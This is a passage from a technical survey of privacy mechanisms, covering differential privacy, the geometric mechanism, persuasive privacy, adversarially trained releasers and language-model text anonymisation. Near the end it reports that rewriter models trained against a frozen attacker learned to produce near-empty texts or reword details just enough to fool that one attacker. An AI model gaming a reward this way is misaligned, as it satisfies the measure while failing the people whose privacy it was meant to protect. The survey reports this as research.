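Shokri also ran an attack that uses Bayes' rule but ignores the distance d. The differentially private mechanisms protected better against this attack than those with only an error floor. That is weak evidence of robustness, because the experiment had set the mechanisms to give the best attack equal error. In a more relevant test, of priors, he gave the adversary extra evidence about each person's most visited places, such as home and work, and let it attack mechanisms he had designed for the original prior. The adversary's error fell against both kinds of mechanism, but less against the differentially private ones.

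Some of that advantage may come from noise, since the differentially private mechanisms also falsified more reports. A comparison at equal utility loss would separate the two effects. In the two-value table, where the mechanisms have equal utility loss, the mixture and the flipping rule do best against the adversary who knows the 90 per cent days, but hiding Bs does best against the one who knows the 50 per cent days. A limit on ε guarantees a minimum level of protection against every adversary, but it is not the best defence against every one of them.

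### Readers whose beliefs nobody knows

Differential privacy removes the prior from the privacy requirement, but the releaser still needs a prior to compare the average utility loss of the mechanisms that meet the requirement. A phone user uses her own, but a statistics office publishes one number for thousands of readers with different beliefs and different uses for it.

For a single count, such as the number of people in a city who had flu in October, the office does not need to know any of this. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, proved that one mechanism is the best possible for every reader at once. They write α for e^(−ε), so a larger α means more privacy. The geometric mechanism adds a random whole number z to the true count with probability

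(1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|z|.

With α = 1/2, the published count is correct a third of the time, and each further step from the true count is half as likely as the one before. Changing one person's record moves the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of 1/α.

Each reader has a prior over the true count i and a loss l(i,r) for acting on the number r when the truth is i. The loss can take any form that never falls as r moves further from i. Readers may also reinterpret the published number, which can greatly reduce their errors. Suppose a ship has a crew of nine, and a reader is sure that either everyone caught an infection or nobody did, with equal odds. With α = 1/2, the reader is wrong two thirds of the time if they take the published count at face value, but only 2 per cent of the time if they read 5 or more as nine and anything lower as zero.

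By the theorem, for every prior and every such loss, a reader who optimally reinterprets the geometric mechanism's output does as well as with the best α-differentially private mechanism designed for that reader alone. The comparison is limited to mechanisms whose output depends only on the count. The office therefore does not need to ask readers what they want, or to weaken everyone's privacy by answering the same question separately for each reader.

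The proof starts from the linear program for one reader, in which the objective depends on the reader but the privacy constraints are the same for everyone. Ghosh and colleagues show that in some optimal mechanism, for any two neighbouring counts, the privacy constraint is tight in one direction at the low outputs and in the other direction at the high outputs, with at most one output in between where it has any slack. If this pattern failed, the designer could reduce the reader's loss by shifting a little probability from a distant output to a nearer one without violating privacy. Merging runs of neighbouring outputs of the geometric mechanism gives every such pattern, and the pattern determines all the mechanism's probabilities. Each reader can therefore recover their own ideal mechanism from the published number by merging outputs.

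Some readers have no prior and care only about the worst case among the counts they consider possible. Gupte and Sundararajan (2010), in *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents*, proved the same result for these readers, again with the geometric mechanism. The result also follows from the Bayesian theorem. Such a reader is in effect playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the true count. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best loss the reader can guarantee equals the loss of a Bayesian reader with the least favourable prior, and the geometric mechanism is already optimal for that prior.

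Cautious readers may need to randomise, though. In one example, a count covers three people, α = 1/4, and the loss is the distance from the true count. If readers treat outputs below 0 as 0 and outputs above 3 as 3, their average loss is 0.45 when the true count is 1 or 2, but 0.26 when it is 0 or 3. A reader who then randomly changes 0 to 1, and 3 to 2, about 18 per cent of the time has an average loss of about 0.40 whatever the true count.

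Gupte and Sundararajan's own proof, which uses linear algebra, also shows that an office can turn the output of a geometric mechanism into that of a more private one by adding noise, without consulting the data again. The office could therefore give a health ministry an accurate flu count, then add more noise to that same count for the public. If the ministry and members of the public pooled their counts, they would learn no more than the ministry knew alone. If each version had independent noise instead, they could average some of it away.

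An adversary can also use prior knowledge to reinterpret a release. One who knows that either all nine members of a crew caught the infection or none did can learn each sailor's diagnosis with 98 per cent accuracy, even though ε is only 0.69. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, but this adversary's prior ties nine records together. The bound on the adversary's error therefore uses 9ε, and guarantees only that the error is at least 1/512 of what it was before the release.

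### Why the result stops at one count

Universal optimality fails even in the three-place phone example from the first section, where α is 1/3. The table there is the only optimal mechanism at that α for a reader who considers the three places equally likely and wants to name the right one. Another reader may already know that the user is not at the clinic and consider home and the office equally likely. With the best mechanism for that reader, which never reports "clinic", the reader is wrong 25 per cent of the time. With the original table, this reader is wrong 30 per cent of the time, because a report of "clinic" doesn't help distinguish home from the office.

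Brenner and Nissim (2010), in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, use this pair of readers to show that no single mechanism can serve both optimally. To see which statistics have the same problem, they draw a graph with a point for each possible answer and a line between any two answers if changing one person's record can turn one into the other. The graph is a chain for a count (0–1–2 and so on) and a triangle for the phone example. They prove that no universally optimal mechanism exists if the graph contains a loop or, at stronger levels of privacy, if it branches without a loop. This rules out universally optimal mechanisms for sums of values that can exceed 1, histograms with three or more categories, and two or more counts published together. The result holds for both Bayesian and cautious readers.

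Even for counts, the theorem considers only mechanisms that depend only on the total, but readers may also have beliefs about which people make it up. Ghosh and colleagues construct two such readers for a database of three people and show that no mechanism is optimal for both. In *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, Schmutte and Yoder (2022) show that a mechanism that depends only on the count is always good enough for readers who regard the people in the data as interchangeable. They also prove that the geometric mechanism is optimal for any decision in which a reader who believes the count is higher chooses a higher action, such as buying more school buses when more households have small children.

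Sums are different. In one example, a school district needs the number of children under 4 in 100 households. Each household has none with probability 0.89, one with probability 0.09 and two with probability 0.02. With ε = 1, adding geometric noise to the total gives an average squared error of 5.09. Changing the shape of the noise lowers the error only to 4.95, but a mechanism that uses the individual records lowers it to 3.78.

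A simple alternative achieves nearly all of this improvement. If a household goes from no small children to two, the total number of small children changes by 2, but the number of households with small children changes by only 1. An office can therefore publish the second number with much less noise. If the district then scales up the published number to estimate the number of children, its average squared error is at most 3.80.

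This works only because few households have two small children, and the office has to know that in advance. The office can ignore its readers' priors when it releases a single count, but for a sum it can often do better by using a prior, and it must then decide again whose prior to use.

Other changes to the problem also change the best mechanism. *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) argues for Laplace noise, the continuous version of geometric noise, when the statistic is not a whole number. For a count, Laplace noise is slightly worse: with α = 1/2, a reader trying to tell a count of 0 from a count of 1 is wrong 35.4 per cent of the time with Laplace noise and 33.3 per cent with geometric noise. Approximate differential privacy allows small exceptions to the bound set by ε. Under this weaker guarantee, *Differentially Private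 Consistent Release of Counting Queries* (2026) derives a mechanism with the lowest worst-case chance of error. The mechanism randomly either releases the exact count or adds exponential noise that wraps around from the highest count to zero, without revealing which it did.

### Deriving the privacy requirement from a game

In all this work, differential privacy is a condition that the designer imposes from outside. Bon and colleagues instead derive it from a game, adapting an economic model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for revealing information and a receiver then acts on what it reveals. Their framework, persuasive privacy, makes five assumptions:

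1. The releaser publishes the mechanism and the privacy requirement, and neither depends on the data. Otherwise the choice of mechanism could itself reveal the secret.
2. The adversary has a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for it on average.
3. The adversary's loss is exactly the releaser's privacy.
4. For a given prior and data set, the loss of privacy from the release must be at most κ, except with a small probability δ.
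5. This must hold for every possible data set and for every prior in a stated class.

The third assumption is the most pessimistic on average under the adversary's own beliefs, because an adversary with any other aim would do the releaser less harm on that average. If those beliefs are mistaken, an adversary with a different aim could do more harm by accident.

Bon and colleagues define the privacy score S(P,x) as the privacy the releaser has left when the true data set is x and an adversary with belief P takes its best action. The loss of privacy is the score under the prior minus the score under the posterior. They use the difference because, with the posterior score alone, every mechanism would look equally bad against an adversary who already knew everything.

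Suppose the score is logarithmic, like the adversary's loss in the leakage model. In the phone example, if the user is at the clinic and the phone sends "clinic", the probability the company assigns to the clinic rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and the privacy loss is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the phone sends "home", the probability falls to 5 per cent and the privacy loss is −0.69, because the release has misled the company.

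Probabilistic differential privacy requires that when the true data set is x, the output's probability is at most e^ε times its probability under any neighbouring data set x′, except with probability δ. Bon and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to persuasive privacy with κ = ε, a logarithmic score, and priors that give positive probability to only two neighbouring data sets. When δ is zero, probabilistic differential privacy is the same as ordinary differential privacy.

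The proof is short. Let w be the adversary's prior probability for the true data set x, and 1 − w its probability for x′. By Bayes' rule, the loss of privacy after output o is

ln [ p(o|x) / (w · p(o|x) + (1 − w) · p(o|x′)) ].

Suppose o is three times as likely under x as under x′. The loss is then 0.41 at w = 0.5, 0.92 at w = 0.1 and 1.08 at w = 0.01, and it approaches ln 3, or 1.10, as w approaches zero. If o is less likely under x than under x′, the loss is never positive. The loss is therefore at most ε for every w exactly when o is at most e^ε times as likely under x as under x′.

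ε describes the gain of an adversary who was almost certain of something false. An undecided adversary gains much less, but even that could change what it does. The class of priors is also narrow, because an adversary who considers only two neighbouring data sets possible is sure of every record but one. The class excludes the reader who knows that the crew of nine were all infected or all healthy.

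### Guarantees without noise

A mechanism without randomness can satisfy ordinary differential privacy only if its output is the same for every dataset. Persuasive privacy allows exact releases if the releaser is willing to exclude some adversaries from consideration.

One example is the exact average of n people's values. Bon and colleagues use a score that depends on the mean and variance of the adversary's belief about each person, and limit the adversary to Gaussian priors that satisfy two conditions. The square of the adversary's error in predicting the average must be at most r₁ times its variance for that average. The other condition, with a parameter r₂, prevents any one person from accounting for too much of the adversary's total uncertainty, and allows less of this the more strongly the adversary believes that people's values are related. Releasing the exact average then costs each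 person at most

κ = r₁ + ln r₂.

If the adversary is equally uncertain about 100 people and considers their values independent, ln r₂ can be as low as 0.01. With r₁ = 1, κ is then 1.01, and almost all of it comes from r₁ because the release reduces the adversary's variance for each person by only 1 per cent. The r₁ term matters for an outlier, such as someone whose salary alone explains why the average was higher than the adversary expected.

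The condition on r₂ excludes an adversary who already knows 99 of the 100 values and could find the last one by subtraction. Differential privacy is meant to withstand exactly this kind of adversary. The guarantee might be enough for an office that publishes one average salary for a large town, but not for a firm whose staff know what most of their colleagues earn.

The other example is cell suppression, in which an office publishes a table of counts but blanks out those below a threshold h. Bon and colleagues treat counts of at least r as harmless and require h to be at least r. If the adversary believes each cell has a probability of at least α of being below h, and considers the cells independent, the loss of privacy is at most −ln α. (This α is unrelated to the one in the geometric mechanism.) The bound is 0.69 for α = 0.5 and 3.0 for α = 0.05. It is higher for the smaller α because an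 adversary who expected a large count learns a lot from seeing a blank. Published tables often include totals, though, and a reader can work out a single blank in a row by subtracting the other cells from the row's total. Bon and colleagues leave tables with such constraints to future work.

### Repeated releases and processed ones

Differential privacy is popular partly because the guarantees for separate releases can be summed into one guarantee for all of them. In persuasive privacy, two releases with limits κ₁ and κ₂ and failure probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ together have a limit of κ₁ + κ₂ and a failure probability of δ₁ + δ₂, but only if the class of priors is closed under updating. This condition is needed because the adversary's posterior after the first release is its prior for the second, and the second guarantee covers only priors in the class.

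Priors on two data sets pass this test, because updating such a prior changes the two probabilities without adding a third data set. The guarantees for exact releases fail it, because an adversary who learns an exact average has no uncertainty left about that average, and the class of Gaussian priors does not allow such a belief. The rule for adding up guarantees therefore does not cover a second exact average. It should not, since the average salary of 100 people and the average without one of them together reveal that person's salary. Cell suppression also fails the test, because an adversary who has seen a count above the threshold gives zero probability to a smaller one.

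Processing the output before release can also cause trouble. Bon and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the releaser publishes the original output, nothing that the adversary computes from it can break the guarantee. If the releaser processes the output and publishes only the result, the guarantee may fail. Here is an example with invented numbers, for ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.05:

| Output | Probability under x | Probability under x′ |
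|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Only output 1 exceeds the permitted ratio of 3, and it occurs 5 per cent of the time, so the mechanism passes. If the releaser merges outputs 1 and 2, the combined output has probabilities of 0.65 and 0.20, a ratio of 3.25. The mechanism then exceeds the limit 65 per cent of the time and fails.

Bon and colleagues reply that this limits how a guarantee can be proved, not the protection itself. Publishing the original output along with the processed one restores the guarantee. They are right that merging outputs cannot help an adversary. But under their remedy, the releaser passes the test by publishing more, including an output that reveals the truth outright. This suggests that the test is flawed, because it counts how often the privacy loss exceeds the limit and ignores by how much. With δ = 0 the problem disappears,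 because the ratio for a merged output cannot exceed the largest ratio among the outputs merged into it.

### What a pass or fail payoff leaves of the equilibrium

In this game the releaser's payoff is 1 if the mechanism meets the privacy requirement and 0 if it does not, so every mechanism that meets the requirement is an equilibrium choice. A phone that always reports "home" meets it, and so does any more useful mechanism within the limit. The releaser therefore cannot use the equilibrium to choose among them.

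The adversary has a smaller role here than in the location game, where the user's mechanism and the adversary's guessing rule are best replies to each other under one shared prior. When the prior is unknown, the privacy requirement must hold against the worst prior for each data set, so the releaser is not responding to any one opponent. For differential privacy, this worst case is a limit that no actual adversary reaches, because an adversary at that limit would give the truth zero probability and could never learn it. The model keeps only the Stackelberg game's order of moves and an adversary who responds as well as its beliefs allow.

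Bon and colleagues suggest choosing among the mechanisms that satisfy the privacy constraint by adding a second criterion, such as statistical efficiency. The releaser then minimises a loss under that constraint, as in Shokri's programs, and the average loss again depends on a prior. The geometric mechanism is the best choice for a single count under every prior, but for most other releases the releaser has to decide whose prior to design for.

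## Training a releaser against a trained adversary

Most of the mechanisms so far are tables of probabilities, with a row for each possible input. This works for places on a map, but many other kinds of data have more possible values than any computer could store. A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^96,330 forms. A household's electricity use, read every quarter of an hour and rounded to 100 levels, can take 10^192 forms in a day, and a 20-word comment from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^94.

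The prior is just as much of a problem. The Lausanne researchers could estimate it by counting one person's visits to 30 regions, but a hospital with 10,000 scans has seen almost none of the possible scans, so it can't usefully estimate the probability of the next one by counting.

Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, replaced the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. This network computes the release from the data and random noise. A second network, the adversary, takes the release as input and assigns a probability to each value of the secret. Neither network needs a prior, because both learn from a sample of records. Other researchers had already trained networks to remove attributes from data. Huang and colleagues set a fixed limit on how much the data may change, called the method generative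 adversarial privacy, and checked it on games they could solve exactly.

### Two networks taking turns

Let x be the data worth publishing, s the secret, z the noise, g the releaser's network and h the adversary's. The game is

max over g, min over h of E[ℓ(h(o), s)], where o = g(x,s,z), subject to E[c(o,x)] ≤ Q.

E is an average over records and noise, ℓ is the adversary's loss, c is the cost of releasing o in place of x, and Q is the cap on utility loss. If the releaser cannot use the secret, g takes only x and z.

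The natural loss would be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, but it is useless for training. Networks learn by small changes to their weights in whichever direction improves the result, and a small change usually alters no guesses at all. Huang and colleagues therefore train with logarithmic loss, whose lowest possible average is the conditional entropy of the secret. Each round of training then goes as follows:

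1. Draw a small batch of records and run them through the releaser's network.
2. Hold the releaser fixed and adjust the adversary's weights to lower its loss, for k passes.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the releaser's weights for one pass, in the direction that raises the adversary's loss.
4. Stop if the weights have settled. Otherwise draw a new batch.

To enforce the cap, step 3 subtracts the penalty ρ · max(0, average cost − Q) from the releaser's score. The coefficient ρ grows each round, so the same violation is penalized more in later rounds. For convex problems, this procedure converges to the solution of the capped problem. Networks are not convex in their weights, so for them the procedure is a heuristic without this guarantee.

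### Where the exact answer is known

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two problems small enough to solve. In the simpler one, the data x and the secret s are one bit each. x might be whether a home's electricity use is high at noon, and s whether anyone is in. Suppose each value of x is equally likely and the two bits agree three times in four, so an adversary who sees x can guess s correctly 75 per cent of the time.

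A releaser who cannot see s can only flip x at random. On average, three-quarters of the flips fall on records where the two bits agree, which misleads the adversary, and the rest fall on records where they disagree, which helps it. Flipping a fifth of the records therefore lowers the adversary's accuracy from 75 to 65 per cent. A releaser who can see s flips only records where the bits agree, which lowers the accuracy to 55 per cent for the same utility loss. This releaser can reduce the adversary to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, by flipping a quarter of the records, while random flipping requires half.

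The networks learned from 10,000 simulated records. Huang and colleagues then computed how accurately the best possible attacker, who knows the learned mechanism and the true probabilities, could guess the secret. This accuracy was at most about 3 percentage points higher than against the exact solution. As in the location game, many mechanisms are equally optimal when the releaser cannot see the secret, and the training does not favour any of them.

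In the other problem, x is a number. It follows a bell curve centred on −3 for one value of the secret and on 3 for the other, and both curves have a variance of 1. The mechanism moves the two groups towards each other and adds Gaussian noise, with a cap on the average squared change. The table gives the best attack's accuracy in per cent, first when the two secrets are equally likely and then when one is three times as likely as the other:

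| Cap | Equal odds, trained | Equal odds, exact | Odds of 3 to 1, trained | Odds of 3 to 1, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 80.2 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

At equal odds, training came close to the optimum. At 3 to 1 with a cap of 3, it fell short of it, which is noticeable only by comparison with the exact column. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 should have cut the adversary's accuracy by more than 5 points but cut it by less than 1, and the trained mechanism moved the groups towards each other by less than it had with a cap of 2.

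Here too, the releaser does much better if it can see the secret. When the secret's two values are equally likely and the cap is 9, a releaser that can only add Gaussian noise leaves the adversary 82.9 per cent accurate. One that sees the secret can also move the groups, which reduces the adversary's accuracy to 50 per cent.

These comparisons test the training procedure more than neural networks. The releaser in the Gaussian problem had four numbers to learn, two shifts and two amounts of noise, and the "exact" solution comes from a search over the same four. Huang and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because the best noise of any shape is too hard to find, so the solution is exact only for mechanisms of that form. A network that alters photographs has far more weights, and there is no exact solution to compare it against.

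*Finding Solutions to Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Kim, Kong and Jeong, 2018) trains a releaser to hide the subject's gender in photographs by adding a limited amount of noise. On 5,538 pictures of hands, the adversary's accuracy fell from 91.6 to 58.7 per cent, while classifiers for skin colour, left or right hand, and rings or nail polish lost almost no accuracy. On 4,000 pictures of faces, the adversary's accuracy fell from 73 to 53 per cent, though an adversary that starts at only 73 per cent is a weak test. Kim and colleagues report that the method succeeded against a fixed adversary but that they did not see the training converge.

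### Three things training does not promise

A network's loss is neither convex nor concave in its weights, so von Neumann's theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists for the two networks. Even when an equilibrium exists, training the networks in turns can fail to reach it. For example, suppose a releaser holds a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It releases the bit unchanged with probability a, and otherwise flips it. The adversary guesses that the secret matches the released bit with probability b, and otherwise guesses the opposite. The adversary is right with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and in equilibrium a and b are both 1/2.

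If a starts a little above 1/2, the adversary gains by raising b. Once b is above 1/2, the releaser gains by lowering a, and keeps lowering it past 1/2 until the adversary has brought b below 1/2. With small steps, the pair (a, b) circles the equilibrium without getting closer. If training stopped at a = 0.6, an adversary who knew this would be right 60 per cent of the time.

The adversary's k passes partly solve this problem. If the adversary fully adapts to the current mechanism before each releaser step, a moves towards 1/2 and stays within about one step of it. Kim and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to score the releaser against every earlier version of the adversary so that it remains effective against them.

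The adversary's response may also fall short of the best one, because a network can learn only the patterns that its design, data and training time allow. Any loss above the conditional entropy makes the release look safer than it is. In the Gaussian test, the best attack beat the trained adversary by at most 1.6 points, but the adversary's input was a single number. With a photograph, the releaser may raise the adversary's loss by moving the revealing details into patterns that this particular network does not detect.

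Finally, the releaser stops learning when it publishes, but anyone who has the mechanism can run it on their own labelled examples and train a new adversary network on the output for as long as they like.

### A new attacker on a finished release

Song and Shmatikov (2019) carried out that attack in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They studied systems in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the output, called a representation, to a server that runs the rest. The phone's layers had been trained against an adversary to keep the representation useful for one task while hiding an attribute, which is called censoring. Song and Shmatikov then trained a new attacker on the finished representations, using the same design as the original adversary and a labelled data set half the size of the training set.

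They also tried a "de-censoring" attack, in which the attacker first learns to turn a censored representation into one from an uncensored network of its own. The attacker's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Data set and secret | Most common answer | No censoring | Censored | De-censored | Accuracy on the useful task, before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, age | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 84.3 → 80.2 |
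| Faces (UTKFace), race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 |
| Faces (FaceScrub), identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 98.8 → 97.9 |
| Places, type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| Tweets, author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 76.2 → 58.0 |
| Yelp reviews, author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 57.8 → 56.8 |

Censoring did little to hide ages or the authors of tweets, and in the case of the tweets it ruined the useful task. The de-censored figure for FaceScrub is above the uncensored one, which must reflect a better attack, since processing a representation cannot add information to it. (The paper gives the gain there as 12.24 points, but its own accuracies differ by 10.14.)

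The releaser maximises a weighted sum of usefulness and secrecy, and the best solution may leak some information, so a leak alone does not prove that training failed. But giving secrecy more weight should have reduced the leak, and instead it mostly worsened performance on the useful task. The attacker even became more accurate at inferring race and identifying Yelp reviewers. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the simulated adversary dominates the rest of the training.

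Their claim that censoring cannot work is stronger than their results support. They also tested a method that limits mutual information directly, without a trained adversary. On the places data, it reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.3 per cent, or 3.1 after de-censoring, compared with 1.4 for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy on the useful task fell by only 1.6 points. On FaceScrub, the method cut the identification rate to 10.6 per cent, or 16.4 after de-censoring, and lowered accuracy on the useful task by about one point.

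Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer race from the representations of new faces. The attacker was right about 61 to 62 per cent of the time, nearly as often as with a classifier trained on faces of every race. This leak is harder to defend against because a releaser can only train against an adversary for a secret it has thought of and has examples of.

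*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves a theorem about this. Least-privilege learning aims for a representation that serves one task and reveals nothing else. The paper shows that the more useful a representation is, the more it must leak unintentionally, whatever the training technique. A releaser therefore can't hide everything except the task and has to choose which secret to protect. The theorem doesn't rule out hiding one chosen secret. For example, a releaser who holds two independent bits can publish one and reveal nothing about the other, and the releaser in the electricity example hides s completely by flipping a quarter of the records.

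### One model rewrites, another guesses

Language models have revived the trained adversary, because they can guess a good deal about a writer without any special training. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment from someone who walked past the "left shark thing" after final exams. The left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer lived there. Commercial tools that remove names, addresses and places leave the comment unchanged because it contains none.

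In adversarial anonymisation, one language model guesses personal attributes such as age, sex and location from a comment and explains its reasoning. Another model then rewrites the passages that led to those guesses. The two models repeat these steps on the new version until the first makes no more guesses or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Both models' weights stay fixed throughout.

Staab and colleagues also measured success differently. Earlier tests counted the share of sensitive phrases that a tool removed. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25, a tool that removes one of the two phrases scores half, yet either phrase reveals their age. Staab and colleagues instead asked a strong language model to guess again. After three rounds, its accuracy on real Reddit comments fell from 66.3 to 45.3 per cent. Participants in a 50-person study preferred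 the models' rewritten texts.

The same method does better with newer models. When Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, the adversary's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 36.5 per cent on one set of Reddit-style texts, and from 60.7 to 33.4 per cent on SynthPAI, a set of synthetic comments with labelled attributes. Utility was 0.79 and 0.72 respectively, on a scale where the original text scores 1. Their own method first infers the writer's purpose, then keeps the details that purpose needs. It raised utility to 0.92 on both sets, but the adversary's accuracy on SynthPAI was 41.0 per cent rather than 33.4.

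The original method works best with large models on a company's servers, so users must send the company their private text to make it private. Much of the later work has tried to make the method run on the user's own machine.

### Smaller models and wasted edits

A small model used as the guesser flags leaks that do not exist, and the rewriter removes them until little of the comment is left. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts a third model, the arbitrator, between the two. It checks the guesser's reasoning for each leak and grades the leak as high, medium, low or invalid. The rewriter acts only on leaks whose grade justifies an edit, and the process stops when none are left.

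The test used 525 synthetic conversations (PersonalReddit) and 885 posts that disclose health conditions. The adversary that scored the results was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with 685 billion parameters, against 7 or 8 billion for the small ones. It guessed correctly on 44.4 per cent of attributes in the original conversations and 49.4 per cent in the original posts. After anonymisation, its accuracy and the utility of the text were:

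| Rewriting model and data | No arbitrator | With arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, conversations | 19.5%, utility 0.73 | 21.3%, utility 0.88 |
| Llama3-8B, health posts | 15.9%, utility 0.82 | 11.4%, utility 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversations | 23.0%, utility 0.87 | 25.3%, utility 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, health posts | 20.0%, utility 0.89 | 17.5%, utility 0.91 |

The arbitrator improves utility but slightly reduces privacy on the conversations, and it improves both on the health posts. Human reviewers checked 200 of its decisions and found that it recognised 95 per cent of the real leaks when it ran on Llama and 86 per cent when it ran on Qwen. About four in ten of the leaks it accepted as real were false alarms.

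Duan and colleagues justify the design in economic terms, as a limit on how much utility the rewriter may give up per unit of privacy gained. The arbitrator never computes that ratio, so its grades are only a proxy for it. They also concede that they cannot guarantee protection against stronger future models or attackers with background knowledge. This limitation matters because later models can still attack a comment after it is published, and stronger models have already appeared.

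*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) improves a model's instructions without changing the model, starting from one generic sentence. A model of 24 to 30 billion parameters applies the instruction to a few texts, receives the resulting privacy and utility scores, and proposes a better instruction. The search keeps instructions that no other beats on both scores, and later rounds add written explanations of what went wrong. It needs only 111 training and 111 validation examples per task, and at most 1,500 calls to the model.

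The instructions improved most where the task was to mask listed items. On European court cases, the share of sensitive phrases that Qwen3-30B masked rose from 36 to 92 per cent, with no loss of utility. The gains were smaller against an adversary that guesses. On SynthPAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to guess the attribute in 12.6 per cent of cases with the starting instruction and 22.5 per cent with the learned one. It failed in 64 per cent of cases against the method of Staab and colleagues running on GPT-5, but utility was 57.6 out of 100 rather than 94.4. Of the five tasks, only SynthPAI and a set of biographies involve a guessing adversary. The others measure masked phrases, leaked identifiers or changes in writing style.

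### Training the rewriter against a frozen attacker

*AgentStealth* and *GRASP* come closest to the networks of 2017 because they change the rewriter's weights. Both start with Llama-3.1-8B and train it on examples from a larger model to rewrite text and guess attributes. They then freeze a copy as the attacker and train the rewriter against it by reinforcement learning. The rewriter produces several versions of each text, and training makes the versions that score above their average more likely.

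*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of a text a privacy score of 1 if the frozen attacker names the wrong attribute and 0 if it names the right one, and weights this score equally with utility. In a test on 200 synthetic texts, guesses were wrong for 63.7 per cent of attributes and utility was 0.79, compared with 56.7 per cent and 0.74 for the method of Staab and colleagues on the same small model. Little of this gain came from reinforcement learning against the attacker, since the model had already reached 62.6 per cent and 0.78 before that stage.

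Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, found that a rewriter trained with a reward of this kind learned to keep a revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead the frozen attacker, but a stronger attacker was not misled. They therefore penalise every confident guess the attacker makes, right or wrong, so that the rewriter has to delete the detail. A rewritten text also gets the worst possible score if its utility falls below a floor, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original. Without a length limit, the rewriter learned to produce almost empty texts, which leak nothing.

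The evaluation used held-out SynthPAI comments, 723 ordinary ones and 500 harder ones that reveal attributes only through context. The attacker was GLM-5, which guessed without any special training. Its accuracy and the utility of the text were:

| Version of the text | Ordinary comments | Harder comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0%, utility 1.00 | 78.1%, utility 1.00 |
| Staab and colleagues' method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5%, utility 0.88 | 45.4%, utility 0.88 |
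| GRASP, best balance | 26.0%, utility 0.82 | 37.9%, utility 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5%, utility 0.68 | 33.2%, utility 0.71 |

The utility scores overstate the quality of the rewritten texts because they average readability, freedom from invented content and preservation of meaning, and a fluent model almost always scores well on readability. On meaning alone, GRASP's best-balanced texts scored 0.61 on the ordinary comments and its most private ones 0.42. Many of these comments are readable but no longer express what their writers meant.

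Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a rewriter with the flawed reward to measure its effect. In a comparison over three rounds, GLM-5's accuracy with the flawed reward was 25.2 per cent instead of 23.4 on the ordinary comments, and 43.0 instead of 37.7 on the harder ones. This 2026 result directly supports Song and Shmatikov's objection, since a rewriter trained against one attacker did learn to fool that attacker in particular. It also suggests a partial answer, because a better reward closed some of the gap without a stronger attacker in training. The reward in *AgentStealth* has the same weakness in principle, although its rewriter may have exploited it less.

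### A good reply to one adversary

None of the text methods computes an equilibrium, because the adversary's guessing rule is never a best reply to the rewriter. In *AgentStealth* and *GRASP*, the attacker stops learning before the rewriter starts, so the training solves only the releaser's half of the game. In the loops of Staab and Duan and their colleagues, the guesser responds to each new version of the text by reading it again, but it never learns how the rewriter tends to work. Loiseau and colleagues optimise their instructions against a fixed set of scores. Each method therefore finds a good reply to one adversary, and the figures estimate how well that reply works against another.

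The 2017 method aims at an equilibrium, because both networks keep learning, and it mostly came close to one on its two small problems. Its guarantee is weaker than the linear program's, because training tests only the attacks that the adversary's network learns, while the program checks every guess the adversary could make for each output.

Using a stronger model to score the rewritten text, as Duan and colleagues and *GRASP* do, partly answers the objection. But GLM-5 and DeepSeek treat a rewritten comment like any other. An adversary who knows the mechanism, as the game models assume, could run the rewriter on thousands of comments whose writers' attributes are public and train a model on the results. That model might learn, for example, that the rewriter turns "uni days" into "weekdays", and then treat "weekdays" as a possible sign that the writer is a student. *AgentStealth* comes closest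 to this because its attacker was trained partly on anonymised text, but that text came from an earlier system, not the final rewriter.

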